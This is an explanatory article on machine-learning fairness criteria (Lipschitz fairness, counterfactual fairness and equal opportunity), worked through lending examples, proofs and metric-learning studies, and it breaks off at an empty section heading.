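# Lipschitz fairness, counterfactual fairness and equality of opportunity in machine learning: what each requires, where they conflict, and how to choose

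## What are the three criteria, and what is needed to compare them?

Lipschitz fairness, counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity are three mathematical criteria for judging whether a machine-learning system treats people fairly when it scores or selects them. Such systems help banks decide whom to lend to, employers decide whom to interview and courts estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They learn from records of past decisions and outcomes, so they can also learn past discrimination. Researchers in algorithmic fairness disagree about exactly what a fair system must do. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed Lipschitz fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity, which requires that people who merit a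 good outcome get it equally often in every group. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the criterion of that name, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant because its software predicts that she will not repay. Under Lipschitz fairness, she could complain that the bank approved someone just like her. Under counterfactual fairness, she could complain that the bank would have approved her had she belonged to another group. Under equality of opportunity, she could complain that, among people who would repay, the bank turns down those in her group more often than those in other groups. The first complaint requires another applicant's file, the second an account of how her life would have differed had she belonged to another group, and the third statistics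 about many applicants.

### Notation and base rates

In the notation used here, A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the bank must not discriminate. X stands for the other recorded features, such as income, savings and postcode. Y is the target, the outcome the bank wants to predict, which is 1 if the applicant repays (or would repay, given the loan) and 0 if she defaults. Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the prediction and here also the decision, which is 1 if the bank approves and 0 if it refuses. Often the software first produces a score, and the bank approves everyone above some threshold. None of the criteria determines which attributes deserve protection; Kusner and colleagues, like the others, take that choice as given.

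The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who get a positive prediction, in symbols P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate is the same share among people with Y = 0. A base rate is how common Y = 1 is in a group to begin with. Some invented numbers show how the three fit together:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Repayers the bank approves | 72 | 45 |
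| Defaulters the bank approves | 5 | 10 |
| Base rate | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Approval rate | 77% | 55% |

The approval rates differ by 22 percentage points for two reasons. The bank rejects a quarter of the repayers in group 1 but only a tenth of those in group 0. Group 1 also contains fewer repayers, so even if the bank raised the true positive rate there to 90%, it would approve 64 people in group 1 against 77 in group 0.

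Base rates differ in real lending. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found higher default rates among Black borrowers and among men than among other borrowers on a US online lending platform. These rates don't explain why the groups differ, and prejudice can cause real defaults. Kusner and colleagues sketch a case in which a prejudiced employer refuses to hire someone, who then defaults for lack of a job.

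### Two simpler rules and why they fail

Two older and simpler rules form the background to all three criteria. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Dwork and colleagues call demographic parity "statistical parity". Anyone can check it from the decisions alone, and it catches a gap in approvals no matter which feature produced the gap. It also has two serious faults. First, with the base rates in the table, a bank that predicted perfectly would approve 80 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and demographic parity would forbid this. Second, it would let the bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the totals matched. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice, since a model trained on few examples from a group will choose badly within it. Dwork and colleagues also describe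 a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later cite their failures.

Fairness through unawareness restricts only a model's inputs, by leaving out the protected attribute A. But other features can act as proxies, meaning they carry the same information as A. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as possible proxies. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color, is possible without any record of anyone's race. Several features that look harmless on their own can also reveal group membership together, and a model with enough data will learn the combination even if nobody intended it to.

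British car insurance shows why it is hard to delete the proxies too. Insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, matched policies to census areas by postcode and found that average premiums rise with the share of minority ethnic residents. The gap in Luton was almost £300, but it shrank to £28 on a premium of £627 once the researchers adjusted for expected claims costs, age, urban location and policy details. The expected costs come from the insurers' own models, so the adjustment might seem circular, but actual claims costs generally followed the same trend. Postcode tracks both ethnicity and risk, so an insurer that drops it to remove the proxy also loses information about risk.

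Some proxies come closer to a judgment about a group. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest had used a "Cohort Default Rate" in its underwriting software, with disparate outcomes for applicants. *Disparate Impact Lives Massachusetts Attacks AI in Lending* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that this variable is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college, so it marks an applicant down for defaults by other people from her college. The company settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, without a court finding on the allegation.

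Unawareness can also make a model misjudge whole groups, which is a separate problem from other features revealing A. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans from 2019. They had no access to the lender's own risk score, so they trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The lender's profits fit this pattern. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for men, and loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups. Adding race and gender to the model removed these group errors but barely changed its overall ability to tell defaulters from repayers. US lending law forbids lenders to use such a model. Leaving out race and gender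 favoured Black borrowers here and cost women money, so one cannot assume in advance which groups it will favour.

The platform had no record of anyone's race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses using a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method works because surnames and addresses carry information about race, which is also why deleting the race column removes little of that information from the data.

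### Individual and group criteria

Demographic parity is a group criterion because it constrains averages over groups. An individual criterion constrains how the bank treats particular people. Lipschitz fairness and counterfactual fairness are both individual criteria, since the first applies to every pair of applicants and the second compares how the bank treats each applicant with how it would have treated her had she belonged to another group.

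Equal opportunity is a group criterion, despite its name. Suppose the bank in the table improves its model until it approves 54 of the 60 repayers in group 1. The true positive rate is now 90% in both groups, so the bank satisfies equal opportunity whichever six repayers it refuses, even if it refuses one and approves another with an identical file. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical criteria give meaningful guarantees to the "average" member of a group but not to individuals. A refused applicant also cannot find out whether the guarantee covers her, because it covers only people who would repay and she cannot show that she would without getting the loan.

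Equality of opportunity is still worth comparing with the other two criteria, partly because its name can mislead. Philosophers use the term for a moral ideal about individuals, on which a person's prospects should not depend on morally irrelevant characteristics, and a reader may mistake the statistical criterion for that ideal. More importantly, the three criteria are alternatives for the same purpose, and a bank with one lending model has to decide what to require of it. All three papers reject unawareness and look for something better than demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues present equal opportunity partly as a way to avoid the similarity metric that Lipschitz fairness needs, even though Hardt is also an author of the Lipschitz paper. Kusner and colleagues describe both earlier criteria and argue that neither makes clear how to deal with historical bias.

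### Causal graphs and structural equations

Counterfactual fairness needs a way of stating what causes what. Kusner and colleagues take theirs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A small one for the loan could look like this:

```
A (group) ──► X (savings) ──► Y (repays)
                   ▲               ▲
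                   └── U (thrift) ─┘
```

Group membership affects savings, perhaps through inheritance or past wages, and savings help people repay. U is a background variable, meaning an unobserved cause that no observed variable in the model affects. Here it is thrift, which raises savings and also helps people repay at any given level of savings. The descendants of A are the variables one can reach from A by following the arrows, which here are X and Y but not U.

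The graph leaves out how strong each effect is. Structural equations supply that, with one equation to produce each variable from its direct causes. Together with a probability distribution for the background variables, they make up a structural causal model. Measuring savings in thousands of dollars and thrift in matching units, one might write:

X = 6 + U − 2A

Y = 1 if X + U is at least 9, and otherwise Y = 0

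Suppose an applicant in group 1 has savings of 6. The equation for X implies that her thrift is 2, so X + U is 8 and she defaults. Setting A to 0 while keeping her thrift the same, which modellers call an intervention, raises her savings to 8 and X + U to 10, so she repays. A bank that predicted perfectly would refuse her as a member of group 1. This refusal would not violate equal opportunity, because she would not have repaid, but it would violate counterfactual fairness, because the same bank would have approved her in the other group.

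Some authors use "counterfactual" for a cruder test, which switches A in the applicant's file and leaves every other feature unchanged (described in the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026). Her savings would stay at 6. A model that never reads A passes this test automatically, even if it relies heavily on savings or postcode, so for such a model the test adds nothing to unawareness. Kusner and colleagues instead require the change in A to carry through to everything A causes.

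### What each criterion needs as input

| Criterion | Kind | Input | What the input has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz fairness | Individual | A similarity metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand | Which differences between applicants matter for a loan |
| Counterfactual fairness | Individual | A structural causal model linking A, X, Y and the background variables U | What A causes, and by how much |
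| Equal opportunity | Group | Records of Y, Ŷ and A for the same people | Whether Y measures what the decision ought to depend on |
| Demographic parity | Group | Records of Ŷ and A | Who belongs to which group |
| Unawareness | A rule about inputs | A list of protected attributes | Nothing further, which is its weakness |

The metric must come from outside the lending data. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they consider justifying the assumption that such a metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say this difficulty is why individual criteria have been less common in applied work.

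A causal model is no easier to infer from the data. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds with different causal structures. In one, the most accurate score directly uses the protected attribute or a stand-in for it. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income that bears directly on repayment. Most people would judge the two scores differently, yet the joint statistics of score, outcome and group are identical in both worlds, so someone has to choose between the causal graphs on other grounds. Kusner and colleagues assume that a causal model is available, and they call specifying its equations a strong assumption.

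Equal opportunity can be checked by counting, but the counts need trustworthy labels. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the target may be unreliable or biased. Kusner and colleagues point out that in policing data, where Y records an arrest, Y = 0 can just mean that the police did not catch someone. A bank has a cleaner label in repayment, but it observes repayment only for the people it approved, and the true positive rate also depends on the applicants it refused who would have repaid. The bank may also lack A, because US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics outside mortgages. Coots and colleagues therefore had to work with estimates of race and gender.

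## What does "treat similar people similarly" require?

Lipschitz fairness starts from the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment, but people can disagree about which cases are alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both sides could appeal to the principle in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts. One side could count people as alike when they are equally likely to reoffend, and the other when they have the same risk score. Dwork and colleagues made the principle precise by using one number for how much two people differ and another for how differently a system treats them.

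### The condition

The first number comes from the similarity metric d. For any two applicants x and y, d(x, y) is 0 if they are alike in everything that matters for the loan, and grows as they differ more. For now, we take the metric as given.

The bank's decision rule, M, assigns each applicant a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. Computer scientists call such a rule a randomized classifier. D measures how far apart two of these distributions are. The rule satisfies Lipschitz fairness if, for every pair of applicants,

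D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

A function is Lipschitz if its outputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between its inputs. Here the multiple is 1.

With only two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, the condition is that two applicants' chances of approval differ by at most the distance between them. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

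### Why the rule has to use chances

Suppose three applicants, a, b and c, have distances d(a, b) = 0.2, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.5, and the bank makes only plain yes-or-no decisions. Any two applicants then get either the same treatment, at a distance of 0, or opposite treatment, at a distance of 1. All three distances between applicants are below 1, so the bank has to approve all three or refuse all three. In a long chain of applicants where each is less than 1 away from the next, the first and the last must also get the same decision, however different they are.

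Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove a general version in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. If applicants' features vary continuously, any yes-or-no rule that approves some and refuses others has a boundary, and two people on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily similar. Choosing one such rule at random from a short list helps only partly. With ten rules, some pair of nearly identical applicants would still get opposite decisions about one time in ten or more.

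Deciding loans by lottery may seem unfair. The Lipschitz condition limits how much similar applicants' chances of approval can differ, but it doesn't guarantee them the same decision. If the bank tosses a separate coin for each applicant, two identical applicants with a 50% chance each will get different answers half the time. Wu and colleagues analyse a simple remedy, in which the bank draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose approval probability reaches it. Identical applicants then always get the same answer, and any two applicants get different answers with a probability equal to the difference between their approval probabilities. The drawback is that every decision depends on the same draw, so if everyone has a 50% chance, the bank approves everybody or nobody. Once drawn, the threshold is also an ordinary cut-off, so an applicant just below it can still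 point to someone almost identical who got the loan.

### Two ways to measure the gap in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. Total variation adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|, summed over outcomes o

For a yes-or-no decision this is just the difference between the two approval probabilities. The other choice, the relative l-infinity distance, uses ratios. For each outcome it takes the larger probability divided by the smaller, and D is the logarithm of the largest such ratio:

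D_∞(P, Q) = max over o of log( max{ P(o)/Q(o), Q(o)/P(o) } )

| Two applicants' chances of approval | Total variation | Relative l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0% and 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| 10% and 90% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. Total variation is the same for a rise from 1% to 2% as for a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first doubles someone's chances. Under the relative distance, a bank that gives one applicant any chance of approval must give some chance to everyone at a finite distance from her.

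The two distances also need different scales for d. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to be close to 1 for very different people, or the condition will needlessly require the bank to treat them similarly. The relative distance has no upper limit. Under it, people count as similar when d is far below 1, and the condition hardly constrains the bank when d is far above 1. For the same d, the relative distance gives a stricter condition because it is never smaller than total variation.

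The relative distance also connects fairness to differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without exposing anyone in it. If we replace the applicants with databases and define the distance between two databases as a small number ε times the number of records in which they differ, the Lipschitz condition becomes the definition of ε-differential privacy. Changing one record can then change the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and colleagues use this connection to borrow a privacy technique, the exponential mechanism, which produces Lipschitz rules with less computation than their general method.

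### Finding the best rule that meets the condition

A bank can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance, so the condition alone doesn't determine which rule to use. Dwork and colleagues add a loss function, which gives the decision-maker's loss from assigning each outcome to each person. The best fair rule minimizes the average expected loss, provided that every pair of people satisfies the Lipschitz condition and each person's probabilities add up to 1.

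This is a linear program because the loss and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. One can replace each absolute value in total variation with a pair of linear inequalities, as de Raaij (2026) explains in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes.

Suppose the bank expects a payoff of −1 from lending to a, −0.2 from lending to b and +1 from lending to c, and nothing from a refusal. Writing p for the probability of approval, it wants to maximize

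−p(a) − 0.2 p(b) + p(c)

subject to

|p(a) − p(b)| ≤ 0.2, |p(b) − p(c)| ≤ 0.3, |p(a) − p(c)| ≤ 0.5

with each p between 0 and 1. Rearranging the payoff gives the answer without a computer:

(p(c) − p(b)) + 0.8 (p(b) − p(a)) − 0.2 p(a)

The first bracket is at most 0.3, the second is at most 0.2, and the last term cannot increase the payoff. So the payoff is at most 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46. The bank reaches this maximum with approval probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

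| Rule | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lipschitz, total variation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Lipschitz, relative l-infinity | 0.348 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.14 |
| Lipschitz, yes-or-no decisions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bank expects to lose money on b, but it gives her a 20% chance because each percentage point it adds to her chance lets it add one to c's. The condition also hurts c, a good risk whom the bank refuses half the time because she resembles people who are bad risks. The relative distance costs the bank much more here, though a regulator who preferred it would presumably increase the distances in the metric to compensate.

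Dwork and colleagues deliberately have different people supply the metric and the loss function, because they do not trust the decision-maker. The decision-maker has no say over the metric but can choose any loss function. Under the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser could target people with good credit and another could target people with bad credit. Their main example is an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One then used to decide which credit card to show them. If the sorting meets the Lipschitz condition, so does any choice of card that depends only on the segment, so the network can guarantee fairness without checking how the bank uses the segments.

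The program grows quickly with the number of people. A bank with 10,000 applicants has almost 50 million pairs to constrain. A rule for future applicants has to cover every possible file, and 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion files. Many later methods therefore apply the condition only to pairs within some radius of each other. In the example, a radius of 0.3 would drop the constraint on a and c without changing anything, because the other two constraints already imply it.

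Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, find even the local version too restrictive, because a few difficult pairs can force large changes to the whole model. They instead compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, which gives everyone a score and shows whose prediction differs from that average. This requirement is weaker, as they acknowledge, because differences can cancel out. For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 50% gets a perfect score if her two equally close neighbours have predictions of 20% and 80%.

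### Different people may still get the same treatment

The condition limits how differently two people can be treated, but it never requires treating them differently. *What's fair about individual fairness* gives the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. This system treats similar people similarly, but an applicant who would have done well at college still has good reason to complain.

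Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states the missing half of the requirement as an "inverse Lipschitz condition", D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y), which would forbid treating people more alike than they are. Eva considers it at least as compelling as the original. For instance, if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be unfair to predict similar rates for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts some doubt on this intuition with the example of airport screening, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers pose different risks, and many people consider this uniform treatment fair.

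Dwork and colleagues rely on the loss function to make decisions differ between people. In the example this works well, and the bank treats each pair of applicants as differently as the metric allows, but only because it gains from lending to c. A lender that expected to lose on all three applicants would refuse them all and still satisfy the condition.

### What demographic parity lets through

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which a decision-maker satisfies demographic parity and still treats individuals badly.

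"Fairness Through Awareness" calls the first "reduced utility". Suppose one group's culture steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the other group does the reverse. An organization that looks for talent but recruits only from finance can take equal shares of both groups and still get the less talented students from the first group and the most talented from the second. This can happen unintentionally, when the organization ignores group membership, which changes what a finance degree indicates about a student. A good metric would take group membership into account and put the talented engineering students of one group close to the talented finance students of the other. This is the "awareness" in the paper's title.

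They call it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group. In a milder variant, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but nobody checks that it invites the strongest ones. De Raaij's notes give a small numerical example. Two groups each have two qualified and two unqualified members. A classifier that gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other selects half of each, so it achieves perfect parity with 100% accuracy for one group and zero for the other. The Lipschitz condition rules this out whenever the metric puts qualified people from both groups close together, since they must then have similar chances of selection.

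The last case is "subset targeting", which is possible because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser could show a product to the members of one group who are likely to want it and to an equal share of the other group, chosen from those unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advert equally often, but almost everyone who clicks on it belongs to the first group, so a click reveals membership. An advertiser could also reach people with HIV no more often than anyone else and still single out those who have AIDS. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition would hide such information better.

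### How large a gap between groups can remain

The Lipschitz condition does not mention the protected attribute. It still limits how far apart two groups' approval rates can be, and the limit depends on how differently the groups are spread over the metric. Suppose every applicant resembles a, b or c from the earlier example, in these proportions:

| | Like a | Like b | Like c |
|---|---|---|---|
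| Group 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If each group is a heap of earth spread over the three positions, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Here that means moving 30% of group 1 from a to c, a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with total variation as D, no Lipschitz rule can make the groups' approval rates differ by more than the earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz rule reaches that maximum. The rule worked out above, with approval probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, reaches it here by approving 31% of group 0 and 16% of group 1, a gap of 15 percentage points. Without the Lipschitz condition, the bank would approve only people like c, with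 a gap of 30 points.

The upper limit comes from matching members of one group with members of the other. Within each match, the chances of approval differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' approval rates differ by at most the average distance across all matches. This holds for every way of matching the groups, so the gap is at most the smallest possible average, which is the earthmover distance.

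To show that some rule reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues treat the search for the worst rule as a linear program that chooses approval probabilities to make the gap between the groups as large as possible while respecting the condition for every pair. Every linear program has a dual, and when a best solution exists, the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual is the problem of moving the earth with the least total work. If the solution contains "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1, one can shift everyone's number by the same amount so that the lowest is 0, which leaves the gap unchanged. The highest is then at most 1, because no two people are more than 1 apart.

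If distances go above 1, the upper limit still holds but may be useless, since an earthmover distance of 5 does not constrain a gap that cannot exceed 1. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, extend the exact result to any two groups of bounded spread by dividing all the distances by a large enough constant. For the relative l-infinity distance, Dwork and colleagues prove only the upper limit and leave the exact result open.

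A Lipschitz rule therefore comes close to demographic parity, without a separate parity constraint, when two groups are similar under the metric. If the groups are far apart, the gap can be large but need not be, because the theorem gives the largest gap that any Lipschitz rule could produce. Miroshnikov and colleagues construct a model that gives very little weight to the one feature on which two groups differ, so the gap in its output stays tiny even as the distance between the groups grows without limit.

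### Fair affirmative action

Sometimes a decision-maker wants parity between groups that the metric places far apart. Dwork and colleagues work through a case with a small minority, here group 1. In a population of 1,000, with the metric splitting people into two tight clusters by credit score, their proportions give these numbers:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak credit | 90 | 90 |
| Strong credit | 810 | 10 |

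A lender shows an advert with good terms to the strong cluster and one with worse terms to the weak cluster. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, even though 90% of group 0 and only 10% of group 1 see the better advert. A lender hostile to group 1 could replace the worse advert with an insulting one, which would drive away 90% of group 1 and only 10% of group 0 and still satisfy the condition.

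Adding demographic parity to the condition does not help. Let w be the chance that someone in the weak cluster sees the better advert and s the chance for someone in the strong cluster. Parity requires 0.1w + 0.9s = 0.9w + 0.1s, which holds only if w = s. Everyone then has the same chance of seeing the better advert, regardless of credit. To satisfy parity any other way, the lender has to treat people with the same credit differently according to their group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues likewise note that if a finished model's predictions differ between groups, any adjustment that removes the difference must use group membership.

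Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity and relax the Lipschitz condition only between members of different groups. Their method first matches each member of group 1 to a lottery over members of group 0. Together the lotteries must cover group 0 evenly, similar members of group 1 must get similar lotteries, and the total distance between people and their matches must be as small as possible. The method then solves the linear program for group 0 alone, with a loss function that also counts what the lender loses on the matched members of group 1. Each member of group 1 is then treated like a group 0 member drawn from her lottery.

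In the example, 90% of group 0 has strong credit, so 90 of the 100 matches for group 1 must be to people with strong credit. The ten strong members of group 1 take ten of these, and the ninety weak members share the other eighty, so each has an 8 in 9 chance. If the lender still shows the better advert to members of group 0 only if they have strong credit, 90% of each group now sees it. A person with weak credit sees it 89% of the time in group 1 but never in group 0, where she could fairly complain. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove that the average violation between the groups is at most the average distance between the people the method matched.

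Dropping the condition between the groups and requiring parity instead would bring back the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the lender could pick the worst-qualified members of group 1. Matching people over the shortest possible distance prevents this because it pairs well-qualified members of one group with well-qualified members of the other.

Alternatively, Dwork and colleagues suggest replacing the metric with one that stays as close as possible to the original while making the earthmover distance between the groups small. The ordinary Lipschitz condition, applied without exceptions, then produces approximate parity. They connect this with one philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that the original metric misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group should then count as similar to the strongest members of the other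 group, even if their current scores are lower. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. On this view, the applicant with weak credit in group 0 has no complaint, because she and her counterpart in group 1 were never really similar.

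## Who decides which people are similar?

Every guarantee of Lipschitz fairness depends on the metric, which is among the hardest parts of the proposal to justify. Dwork and colleagues say a regulator or a civil rights organization could supply the metric, and they want it to be public so that people can dispute and refine it. If nobody knows the right metric, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on.

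Dwork and colleagues also point out that many institutions already use metrics. A lender that relies on credit scores treats two applicants as similar when their scores are close, and some colleges do the same with a mix of grades and test scores. Publishing these metrics would let outsiders criticize them, which matters because a credit score may reflect past discrimination. They expect machine learning to help with comparisons within one group, but think comparisons between groups may need human judgment, since the same record can mean different things in different groups.

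Nine years later, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) still knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Some researchers have tried to build the metric from human judgments or from data, and others have sought guarantees that don't require a full metric. One could also define similarity with a causal model, but then someone has to supply the model.

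### Questioning a judge

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, starts from a fair-minded judge who can recognize similar applicants but cannot write down a formula. Such a judge can easily say whether applicant a is more like b or more like c. Putting a number on the distance between two people is much harder, and so is keeping hundreds of these numbers consistent. Ilvento's procedure therefore relies mostly on the easy questions:

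1. Pick one applicant, r, as a reference point.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using only easy questions.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two numbers differ by more than a small margin α, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in the list the first person's distance.
4. Take the distance between any two applicants to be the difference between their distances from r.

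Sorting 1,000 applicants takes roughly 10,000 easy questions, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each. This is a lot of work for one judge, but asking about every pair would take almost 500,000 questions. The number of hard questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants or with 1/α, whichever is larger.

Step 4 can underestimate a distance, but it cannot overestimate one by more than α. Underestimates don't make the rule unfair, because a rule that meets the Lipschitz condition for shorter distances also meets it for the true ones. But they can reduce the decision-maker's payoff. In the earlier loan example, the distances were d(a, b) = 0.2, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.5. Step 4 gets all three right with a as the reference point, but with b it puts a and c only 0.1 apart. The bank's best fair rule then gives c a 10% chance of a loan instead of 50%, and the bank's payoff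 falls from 0.46 to 0.1.

Ilvento's remedy is to repeat the procedure with several reference people and keep the largest estimate for each pair. If an applicant is within a distance γ of one of the reference people, her estimated distances to other people are too low by at most 2γ, apart from rounding.

The procedure also assumes that the judge has no explicit biases and never changes her mind, and that if there are several judges, they all agree. Ilvento develops a second version for judges who give imprecise numbers or can't decide some close comparisons.

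### Learning a metric from examples

Mukherjee and colleagues fit a metric to examples of people who should count as alike. They use distances of the form

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y)

where x and y are lists of two people's features and Σ is a matrix of weights. A feature with a large weight counts for a lot, and a feature with no weight doesn't count at all. They propose two ways to learn the weights.

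The first, called EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that a judge calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the distance between the two people. This probability is 100% when d is 0, 54% when d is 1 and 24% when d is 2. EXPLORE then picks the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. Because it treats answers as partly random, it can handle judges who sometimes contradict themselves.

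The other method, FACE, uses groups of examples that should count as similar, such as first names in résumé-screening software. Most of the variation within such a group should come from sensitive attributes like gender and race. FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and gives them no weight. But if its members also differ in ways that matter for the task, FACE removes some of that information too, so Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about who is comparable.

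In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) learn sensitive directions from the data. For example, one can train a simple model to predict gender from the other features and find the direction in which its prediction changes. Their metric ignores differences in this direction. Their method, SenSR, searches for hypothetical people who are close to the real ones under the metric but for whom the main model makes the largest errors. It trains the main model to do well on these people too, so relying on the sensitive direction helps the model little.

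Mukherjee and colleagues combined SenSR with EXPLORE on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark with 14 attributes for 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They called two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income class, and incomparable if they were in different income classes. After learning a metric from these pairs, they removed the direction that predicts gender and trained the model with SenSR. The results are averages over ten runs:

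| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency, marital status | Consistency, gender and race | True positive rate gap, gender | True positive rate gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSR with learned metric | 79.4% | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| The same, without gender as an input | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 0.050 |

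Balanced accuracy weights both income classes equally, although one is much larger than the other. Consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when the researchers change the attribute in their record. The gaps are root-mean-square averages.

Compared with the baseline, SenSR with the learned metric lowered balanced accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and cut the gender gap in true positive rates by almost two-thirds. SenSR alone achieved most of that cut, so the learned metric added little. The pairs came from the income labels, so nobody judged whether any two people in the data were similar. If an employer underpaid a woman because of her gender and she earned less than $50,000 as a result, the method would learn to treat her as comparable to low-earning men.

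### Judgments about pairs, without a metric

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do not use a metric. They show a judge two people, A and B, and offer four answers: treat them alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. A metric cannot express the two one-sided answers, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. The judge's answers don't need to be consistent with each other. An algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that respects them up to a tolerance γ. For example, if the judge says to treat A at least as well as B, A's chance of a good outcome may be at most γ lower than B's.

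Jung and colleagues tried a simpler version on 43 undergraduates, using 5,829 defendants' records from the COMPAS data on reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs and said whether the two defendants should get the same prediction. The researchers then trained separate models for each student. Without any constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of defendants. For some students, a slightly higher error rate removed most of the unfairness they had identified. For others, the trade-off was about as bad as mixing the best model with random guesses.

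Students who demanded equal treatment for more pairs generally got less accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.69. But even among students who named about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions, because the error rates were measured on the training data and the students were neither defendants nor court officials. The variation still makes it hard to accept Ilvento's assumption that judges agree, since a court that used this method would get a different model depending on whom it asked.

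### Guarantees from a few distances

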